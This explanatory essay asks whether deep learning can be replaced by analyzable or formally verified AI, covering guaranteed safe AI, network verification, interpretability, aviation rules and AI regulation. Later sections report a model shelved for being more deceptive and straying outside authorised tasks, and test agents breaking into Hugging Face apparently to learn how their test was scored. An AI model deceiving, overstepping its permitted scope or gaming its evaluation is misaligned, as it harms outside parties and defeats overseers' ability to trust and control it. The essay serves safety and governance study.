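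The first commercial customer, an Australian company with a A$12 million railway signalling project, threatened to sue. The ministry replied that the dispute was "a matter of interpretation", according to a Computer Weekly article reproduced in Windley (1990), *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. A lawsuit was under way by May 1991, when a defence minister told Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved" but that nobody had found an error in its design. The ministry was not using the chip in any safety-critical system of its own (Hansard, 1991, the record of Parliament). The case was dropped before a court ruled.

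In *Negotiating Arithmetic, Constructing Proof*, MacKenzie recalls that he and his colleagues predicted in 1987 that the meaning of mathematical proof would be disputed in court. He also predicted later lawsuits over the internal structure of formal proofs. He claims more broadly that people negotiate what a proof has to contain, though that doesn't make the result arbitrary. In VIPER's case the gaps were real, and anyone could check which levels the proofs connected.

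In the cases where proof won, the parties negotiated earlier. At Darlington, the regulator and the utility agreed on an inspection method in May 1989, three months before the inspection began. Airbus and the authorities worked out what would replace structural coverage before the authorities accepted proofs in place of unit tests. VIPER's sponsors, by contrast, announced a proof first and argued about the word "proof" afterwards. Agreement in advance may therefore be one of the shared conditions, although a pattern noticed only after the results are known deserves extra suspicion.

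Mathematicians met the same problem in 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written with Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines for the proof checker Lean. Two organisations that support Lean and its main library certified it the next day, before anyone had written out the full argument for human readers. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) concludes that the critics of 1979 were right that acceptance is social but wrong about which step would depend on social agreement. People now argue about whether the formal statement correctly expresses the intended theorem.

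They could settle that quickly for the Riemann hypothesis because Alpöge had proved a statement that was already in Lean's shared library. Ten results that OpenAI released in August came with their own definitions, 218 in all. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) report in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that four weeks later mathematicians were still arguing over whether one of them meant what OpenAI said it meant. The statements people had to read took up less than 0.3% of the released files, but very few people knew both the mathematics and Lean well enough to judge them.

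## Whether deep learning has an analyzable replacement

Mathematicians could argue over what OpenAI's ten results meant because each came with a formal statement they could read. Most tasks people give neural networks have no such statement. The earlier displacements required an adequate substitute and something definite to check, and they happened faster when the component had clear boundaries. Some uses of deep learning meet these conditions, while others meet none of them.

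Readable models already predict medical and credit risks nearly as well as networks. For conversation, translation and image recognition, nobody has an analyzable method that performs comparably. Researchers have therefore tried to turn trained networks into ordinary programs, to keep the network but check everything it does, or to find ways to analyze the network itself.

### Recovering a program from a network

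If training has led a network to a good algorithm, engineers might extract that algorithm, write it as code and discard the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses this option. Suppose a small network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s is odd. When a tool runs the network on many strings, the network's memory always holds a value near 0.2 or near 0.9. Reading a 1 switches the memory from one value to the other, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged. The tool can therefore replace the network with one line of code that flips a bit at every 1, and engineers can prove that line correct for strings of any length.

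In 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues at MIT automated the extraction of programs from trained neural networks and recovered working Python code for 32 of 62 simple tasks. A competent programmer could have written most of those programs by hand. Nobody has done anything comparable for a large language model, and there may be no short program to find. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

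If engineers can state exactly what a program must do, a language model can write it, and they may not need to extract one from a trained network. The finished product runs ordinary code that people can test and prove correct. This approach uses the network to write the code but not to run the product, and it works only for tasks that somebody can specify.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues mainly propose to leave the network as it is and check its actions before they take effect. They call such systems "guaranteed safe AI". Each needs a world model that describes mathematically how actions affect the surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

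Suppose an untrusted network controls the water flowing into a tank and can add between 0 and 10 units each minute.

- **World model:** users draw off between 1 and 3 units each minute. The model gives no probabilities within that range.
- **Specification:** the level must stay between 10 and 90 units.
- **Verifier:** a small program works out the highest and lowest levels that an action could lead to, and approves the action only if both are acceptable.

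If the tank holds 84 units and the network proposes adding 9, the level could reach 84 + 9 − 1 = 92, so the verifier blocks the action and a simple backup rule takes over. If the network proposes adding 6, the level will be between 87 and 89, so the verifier allows it.

The backup rule adds 3 units when the level is below 50 and nothing otherwise. Below 50, the level stays the same or rises by up to 2 units. At 50 or above, it falls by 1 to 3 units. A safe action therefore exists at every permitted level, and a tank that starts within the limits will stay there whatever the network proposes. The proof does not depend on the network's weights, so it holds for a network of any size. NASA used the same idea when it limited the adaptive factor on its Moon rocket to a fixed range.

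The guarantee fails if a pipe bursts and the tank loses 20 units in a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula that allows for such errors. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe for *n* steps will actually be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A year has 525,600 minutes. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 59% chance of a safe year. If ε is one in a billion, the guarantee rises to 99.95%. The true chances are better, since a wrong model doesn't always cause a flood. But by the earlier arithmetic for failure-free tests, an engineer would have to watch a tank for about 5,700 years to confirm an ε of one in a billion.

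The method thus requires testing the world model instead of the network. The gain is large when the model consists of well-tested physics, but much smaller when it has to describe how people behave.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for a person to read. They consider 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee, while ordinary testing and automated attempts to provoke bad behaviour fall between 1 and 5. The scale for specifications ends at 7, for a complete account of everything people want in every situation, which nobody expects to write soon.

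Their proposed uses vary just as widely. One is translating C into Rust with a proof that the two programs behave alike, which engineers could start on now. Another is a medical system whose world model is a model of the human body and whose specification calls for precise diagnoses and effective treatment. That specification describes what a good doctor does, but not how a computer would recognise it.

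A DNA synthesiser that blocks requests for pathogens is an intermediate case. Like Darlington's shutdown system, it is a bounded component that makes a simple decision. But the decision depends on which sequences are dangerous, and biologists can't calculate that from first principles. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

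### Specifying harm in an open world

In a tank, only one quantity needs protecting, whereas a general-purpose assistant gives advice on medicine, money and family quarrels. Whether that advice harms anyone depends on who follows it and what happens next, so a formal rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world. A rule against advice that the system "believes" to be harmful would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. Developers could use a measurable proxy for harm instead, but a capable system that optimises against a proxy tends to find the cases where it differs from real harm.

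Dalrymple and colleagues raise most of these difficulties themselves and offer several replies, one of which is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. To model people, it can list everything a person might do and require the verifier to check every possibility. This is sound, but the guarantee may become useless. If the tank's model allowed for users drawing off 20 units in a minute, no permitted inflow could protect a tank that was already low, so the verifier could approve nothing. Similarly, somebody could misuse almost any useful fact, so a verifier that considered every possible reader would block most of an assistant's answers.

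They also argue that an AI that can carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That may be true, but such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can check. Causing harm also takes less knowledge than ruling it out, so an AI could be dangerous without having a model accurate enough to prove that a plan is safe.

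Another reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier for a regulator or a critic to challenge, but people may still be unable to write down enough of them to prove anything useful about a chatbot.

When engineers can't specify what each part of a system should do, the most practical option is to specify the behaviour of the whole system. They can define a car collision in terms of positions and speeds, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. A proof that a car avoids collisions still has to assume something about how often its cameras miss a pedestrian, and engineers can estimate that rate only by testing.

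Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as an encouraging precedent. According to figures they cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the later failure rate was below 0.4% per decade. They credit better theory for the improvement. The comparison supports their case for machines with measurable loads. But everyone already agreed on what counted as a collapsed bridge, so engineers needed theory only to prevent collapses.

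### What ARIA and LawZero had built by late 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, backed the most direct attempt to build guaranteed safe AI, a programme first directed by David Dalrymple. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in tasks such as balancing an electricity grid.

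ARIA soon cancelled the strand of the programme that would have trained specialised systems to use its tools, and moved that strand's £18 million into the tools themselves. According to *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose AI had advanced so quickly that this training no longer made sense. The revised plan in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

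The programme now aims to give AI agents the languages, databases and interfaces for writing formal models and proofs on a large scale, starting with cybersecurity. As of May 2026, this toolkit was fully funded but unfinished, and ARIA had not yet allocated all the money for applications. The programme is due to end in 2027. As evidence that the approach can work, Ammann cites an earlier American military project that used proved software components, including seL4, the core of an operating system. These components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. The proofs concerned conventional software, and a gatekeeper's verifier would also be conventional software.

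Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop an alternative called Scientist AI. It would still be a trained network, but trained only to estimate how likely statements are to be true. LawZero treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and opportunities to act, and wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

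Training has to avoid rewarding a predictor for influencing what it predicts. For example, if a system predicts that a bank will fail, publishing that prediction can start a run on the bank. If the developers later reward the system for having been right, it may learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a training method that never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. The method also separates "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so that the predictor can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. Separate, auditable code would carry out any actions, and a guardrail would withhold answers that the system judged too risky.

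LawZero's researchers argue mathematically that, under stated conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers, which would involve inaccurate probabilities that the training penalises. The argument does not cover honest mistakes, human misuse or larger agents built around the predictor. The guardrail also depends on a network's judgement of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank similar options near the bottom of their scale for specifications.

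The adaptive controllers of 1980 also had correct proofs, but Rohrs's examples showed that those proofs rested on assumptions that do not hold for real machines. LawZero has proposed experiments to test its own assumptions. In July 2026 it had not announced a finished Scientist AI, but it did announce that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which it said would be essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

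### Propagating bounds through a network

Engineers can also try to prove properties of the network itself. Reluplex did this for the small networks in a collision avoidance system for drones by searching through cases. Most current tools start with a faster method that calculates limits on each layer's outputs from limits on its inputs.

Take a network with one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and two units:

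*a* = max(0, *x* + 1)

*b* = max(0, *x*)

An engineer wants to prove that the output of a small network never exceeds 1. The output is *a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are the values of the network's two units for an input *x*. The simplest method tracks only the range of each unit. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that the output lies between −1 and 2. The proof fails, although the property is true, because the upper bound of 2 combines the largest *a* with the smallest *b*, which occur at different values of *x*.

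A better method keeps track of *x* by bounding each unit with a straight line. Since *x* + 1 is never negative here, *a* is exactly *x* + 1. The second unit is never less than *sx*, for any slope *s* between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most

*x* + 1 − *sx*

With *s* = 0, the highest possible value is 2. With *s* = ½ it is 1.5, and with *s* = 1 it is 1, which completes the proof. In a large network, a computer adjusts thousands of such slopes to make the bounds as tight as possible. If they are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases, such as one with a unit on and one with it off, and calculates new bounds for each.

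Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and more than 3,600 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines adjustable slopes with splitting. The problems included these:

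| Network's job | Number of weights | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a simulated quadcopter | 275 | It settles down from any state in a given region |
| Filter sentences sent to a chatbot | About 4,000 | It gives the same verdict throughout a box drawn around a sentence's paraphrases |
| Classify small photographs (vision transformer) | Up to 76,000 | No pixel changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness range alter the answer |
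| Predict the remaining life of an aircraft part | Up to 262,000 | The estimate moves in the right direction, or stays in a set range, when sensor readings change |
| Set power flows in an electricity grid | Up to 680,000 | Violations of physical limits stay below a set size |
| Classify large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | Slight changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values do not alter the answer |

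Some current language models have more than a trillion weights, over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, the largest network in the competition. The gap is wider for transformers, the type of network that language models use. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers and recognised only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network that classified 83.5% of small test photographs correctly, whereas ordinary networks classify well over 95% of them correctly. The winning tool could prove that 66% of the test images would still be classified correctly after changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 classified only 57.2% of the images correctly, and the proven share fell to 35.5%. Across six such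 networks, about 5% of 60,000 proof attempts were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

The tools may contain mistakes too. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, and some problems contain hidden counterexamples to catch tools that "prove" false statements.

Even with unlimited computing power, we would learn little about a chatbot from proving the properties in the table. A proof about one photograph covers only slight variations of that photograph. In the sentence filter, a separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the tiny network that reads those numbers. If the language model places a dangerous sentence outside the box, the proof doesn't cover that sentence.

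The control problems are more promising because engineers can specify stability. The proof that the quadcopter is stable uses an energy-like quantity, as in Lyapunov's method, learned along with the controller. But the proof relies on another small network that approximates how the aircraft moves, so it too depends on the accuracy of that approximation.

### Neurons as evidence

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. They need no specification in advance, and they can study models far too large to verify by proof. The work has been difficult because individual units, or neurons, often seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore trained a second model to separate those jobs, an approach that is open to Rudin's objection that an explanation may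 differ from the thing it explains.

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that in one open language model about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative signals separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated ideas started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

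In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do. A second AI model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text, with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and substituted signals simulated from the descriptions. For strong signals, the simulated ones repaired 73% of the damage that a substitution could repair.

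Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons contribute to a model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron has two uses that look unrelated, but it promotes the word "John" in both, once for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, most of which represented related concepts.

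A model can be too complex to understand as a whole even if its individual parts are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. If 3% of the neurons in the largest model's count were unexplained, each token would involve about 8,600 neurons that nobody understood. This is only an illustration, because it combines figures from different models. By comparison, the pneumonia researchers' additive model had 56 terms.

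Explanations can also look convincing when there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. The standard analysis made so many comparisons that some appeared significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating its uncertainty. Predictions like those of Tigges and colleagues are a step toward such tests, although random text is an easy comparison.

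Interpretability is most useful for finding specific faults. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that examining neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours that developers had deliberately hidden in a model. It also found that most of the methods it tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who looked only at the model's lower test scores would have missed this. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

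Evidence that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is much harder to obtain. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recalls that the field's founders hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Researchers describe a neuron mainly from text they have already run through the model, so an unusual prompt may reveal a role they have not seen. An auditor who finds no dangerous mechanism has some evidence that none exists, as a tester has some evidence of reliability after a clean run, but cannot derive the model's behaviour from the neuron descriptions.

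### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs used to be expensive mainly because people had to write them, as they did at Darlington. In 2026, AI systems write long formal proofs. A small, well-understood program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

This makes enclosures around a network more attractive. An AI could write the tank's verifier, prove it correct, and redo the proof whenever engineers changed the backup rule. It could do the same for the operating system beneath the verifier, where the effort of proof has historically grown too quickly with program size.

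Proofs about networks benefit less directly from AI, because their main constraint is computing time. But AI can also build better tools. Two researchers used Claude to write Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 verification competition. AI can search for certificates too, such as the energy-like quantities in Lyapunov proofs, which are hard to find but comparatively easy to check.

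As proofs become easier to produce, the choice of what to prove matters more. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants people to spend their time auditing those. If one AI writes a program, its specification and the proof, the same misunderstanding may appear in all three, and the proof will still succeed. Intel's engineers and Airbus's developers ran into this problem without using AI.

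AI can still help people choose a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could criticise a draft or find situations in which two drafts conflict. Suppose one draft for the water tank forbids any level above 90 units, and another allows a higher level for up to a minute. An AI could quickly find a pattern of use that briefly pushes the level to 91. The water company and the people who live below the tank would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

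## Who could require a replacement for deep learning

An agreed limit for a water tank is of little use unless someone can reject a controller that might exceed it. In aviation, the FAA in the United States and EASA in the European Union have that power because they decide which equipment may fly. Both are now adapting their rules to machine learning, including neural networks.

### Where aviation authorities admit neural networks

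Under DO-178C and related standards, engineers must trace each part of a program back to a requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) says that training a network breaks this traceability because the designer can't derive requirements that describe the network's inner workings. Test coverage, the share of the code that tests run, also stops being useful. A test of an ordinary program runs only some of its lines, but every neuron in a network takes some part in every answer. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

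Both authorities have responded by limiting what can depend on a network. Engineers grade each aircraft function by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). EASA has said it will at first accept machine learning only at levels C to E, and only if the system learned from labelled examples and stopped learning before installation. SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a joint industry standard with the same limits, according to their slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

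| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit for system failures | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Machine learning in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | Excluded |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | Excluded |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | Covered |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | Covered |

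The authorities apply the hourly limits to whole systems on large airliners, not to software errors. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the cut-off to limited experience and a lack of accepted assurance methods, not to this arithmetic. But the cut-off is close to the point where testing becomes impractical. With a thousand copies running at once, the required test hours would take days for level C and years for level B.

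The FAA wants to start at the bottom of the scale. Its early example is a level D function from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, that recommends a cruising altitude, which the pilot can ignore. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Collins used a small network because the conventional algorithm needed much more computing. In this case, the FAA helped a neural network replace a conventional algorithm.

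The FAA also distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. The X-15's autopilot, which changed its own gain during flight, resembled a learning system. The FAA still treats the safety of learning systems as a research problem and says they may need new regulations.

### What replaces a traceable requirement

EASA calls its main substitute "learning assurance". The developer must define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and test the network on data not used in training. The developer must also show that the copy on the aircraft's computer performs like the original.

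One objective asks for a limit on how much worse the network could do in service than in tests. Statisticians have several such limits. A simple one applies when the developer tests a finished network on *n* fresh, independent examples:

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/*a*) / 2*n*)

Here *a* is the accepted chance that the statement is wrong. Suppose a network misreads 100 of 10,000 runway photographs, or 1%. With *a* at 0.05, the added margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most 2.2%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million photographs. The formula also assumes that the aircraft will meet scenes like those in the test, so if every photograph was taken in summer, the limit does not apply to runways in snow.

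The FAA would rather judge the finished network than the process that produced it. It has listed properties for developers to measure, including the expected error, the completeness of the data and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. These all measure behaviour, although formal proofs about networks could supply some of the evidence.

EASA comes closest to asking for analyzability in its rules on explanation. Developers of safety-related systems must be able to explain a network's outputs well enough for engineers to investigate faults and for pilots to use the advice. They may choose a more readable type of model to do this. But they can also keep a network whose internal logic nobody can fully explain, in which case EASA expects additional safety measures.

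These rules are unfinished. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and had not yet responded to the public comments by September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan 2026). A second proposal is meant to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. The joint standard received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and missed its target of June 2026; the target is now 31 December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page.

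In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and on operations with no person present (EASA (2026)). But a US research report published the same month concluded that assurance and certification still needed significant advances before machine learning could safely enter critical systems (*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026)).

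For now, the authorities are adapting the rules to accommodate networks where a failure would do limited harm, and excluding them where a failure could kill people. This exclusion does not count as displacement, because networks were never the normal choice for critical flight functions.

The FAA expects developers to assess every new version of a trained system before it flies, but the rules for medical devices are more flexible. Since 2022, American law has let a device's maker ask for approval of future changes in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (2024) explained how this works for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The maker describes the planned changes, the tests that each new version must pass and the risks involved. For example, a company might plan to retrain a network on images from a new brand of scanner, provided it still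 found at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of scans. If the agency accepted the plan, the company could release the retrained version without a new application. Canada's nuclear regulator, by contrast, allowed no changes to Darlington's first verified software.

### Legal powers over general-purpose models

Chatbots and other general-purpose models reach the public without anything like an aircraft certificate. The EU's AI Act doesn't require approval before release, but it lets the European Commission intervene afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a risk. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

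Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). But the AI Office unit that oversees the most capable models is small, and one report recommended expanding it to at least 160 people by 2030. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers only if those fail.

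Most large developers, though not Meta, have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU's rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Signatories decide whether to develop or release a model by judging whether its risks are acceptable (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The AI Office can then challenge that judgement.

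The code relies on "model evaluations", a broad term for methods of assessing a model's risks. It does not require developers to derive a model's behaviour from a description of the model. But according to the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories will often need to "adopt at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If somebody developed a practical way to analyze large models, the AI Office could therefore argue that signatories had to use it.

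The American government's powers are less clearly defined. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

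The government has therefore shown that it can remove a model from the market. It is harder to say what evidence would satisfy the government, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). At Darlington and Airbus, the parties agreed on acceptable evidence before the engineers produced it. But a developer who wants to invest in a more analyzable model has no published American standard to meet, and no public part of the framework requires analyzability.

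### Companies as their own gatekeepers

A company's management can also refuse to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said this was because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

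OpenAI made this costly decision on safety grounds, and it says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. But the tests measured behaviour, and the company rejected one product while keeping the technology. Its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was another large neural network.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether such internal decisions are sound. On 20 October METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's claim that in July its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of their safeguards or alignment training.

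METR (2026) nevertheless called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

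METR's reason for agreeing matters for future models. If limited ability is what keeps a model safe, the argument for safety weakens with each more capable model, even if every test so far has gone well. An analysis of how a model would behave could still hold as ability increases, but Anthropic's report did not contain one strong enough to persuade METR. METR also cannot stop a release, so its review can only inform somebody who can.

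In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would let the government block risky training by leading developers. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Developers would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

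According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means regulation that an industry has shaped to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new competitor might not be able to, and Amodei would be helping to write rules for his own company. Applying the law only to leading developers would reduce this problem but not remove it, since a fast-growing rival would eventually fall under it.

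Sacks's objection doesn't address METR's complaint about the evidence. If a company's own report is inadequate, somebody else needs access to the models and records. A legislator could accept both points by having an independent body write the requirements. Either way, Amodei's plan would create a stronger gatekeeper to examine risk assessments and test results, but its measures don't include a preference for models that people can analyze.

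### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Most of the activity seemed aimed at learning how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

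It resembles the accidents in the earlier cases in that the damage reached an outside company, an independent group investigated, and nobody disputes which company's systems were responsible. But METR's explanation does not lead to a repair. Intel's engineers could correct the Pentium's wrong table entries once they had found them. METR explained what the agents were apparently trying to find out, but nobody can tell from that which weights to change, or whether a retrained model would do something similar in another test.

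Intel also had an alternative available, because it was already paying for research on proof. After the break-in, OpenAI could strengthen the barriers around its general-purpose agents, test them more strictly or delay a release, but it could not replace them with equivalent agents that are better understood, because there are none.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). At the start of December, the lawsuit's effects were still unknown. A large penalty could make prevention cheaper than paying for harm, and a settlement could include conditions on how OpenAI tests its agents. But the allegation concerns safeguards, which a company can improve without replacing deep learning.

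The history of steamboats gives some reason to doubt that liability will be enough. Boilers kept exploding under the Act of 1838, which relied mainly on making owners pay for deaths, and accidents fell only after Congress strengthened inspection in 1852. The comparison is far from exact, because a modern software company keeps better records than a steamboat owner did and has more to lose in court. Still, the break-in has so far added to the pressure for safeguards and oversight without producing a comparable demand to replace neural networks.

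### Competition, sunk costs and dependence

A developer that replaced its network with a weaker but more analyzable system would probably lose customers to competitors that did not. The makers of speech recognisers faced the same choice and chose accuracy. A rule that bound every developer would remove this disadvantage, which may be one reason OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. But American law does not bind a developer in China, and no authority can recall every copy of a model whose weights anyone can download.

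Money already spent can make a company more likely to resist a regulator or more likely to comply. Companies with data centres and staff devoted to neural networks have a reason to resist any rule that would make those investments less useful, and lock-in grows as more tools and products depend on the same technology. Yet Ontario Hydro's investment in Darlington strengthened the regulator's position, because paying for a mathematical inspection was better than leaving a nearly finished station idle. An authority that could delay a finished model would have similar leverage to demand better evidence, but much less to demand a different technology, because the developer would have to write off far more.

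Users' dependence limits the authorities as well. When two of Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days in June, customers could use the company's other models or a competitor's. A ban on neural networks for translation or conversation would leave users with far worse tools or none. Regulators seldom impose such a loss on the public unless the danger is obvious, and people still disagree about how dangerous many uses of AI are. A narrow ban is easier to enforce. An authority could exclude networks from one critical function, as aviation authorities do, without affecting chatbots.

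### Whether regulators should choose the technology

Even a regulator with the power to dictate which technology developers use may be wise not to, because the type of technology is an unreliable guide to safety. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had separate modules with readable outputs, while researchers have proved safety properties of small neural networks that turn measurements directly into collision-avoidance advice. A rule requiring separate modules would have permitted the Uber car's design and forbidden those networks.

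Rules about methods also go out of date. The old standard for airliner software called for tests, so Airbus had to negotiate an exception before it could use proofs. The standard protected passengers well, but its writers had not expected a more analyzable method, so it delayed one. A rule requiring today's best method for examining networks could also delay a better one.

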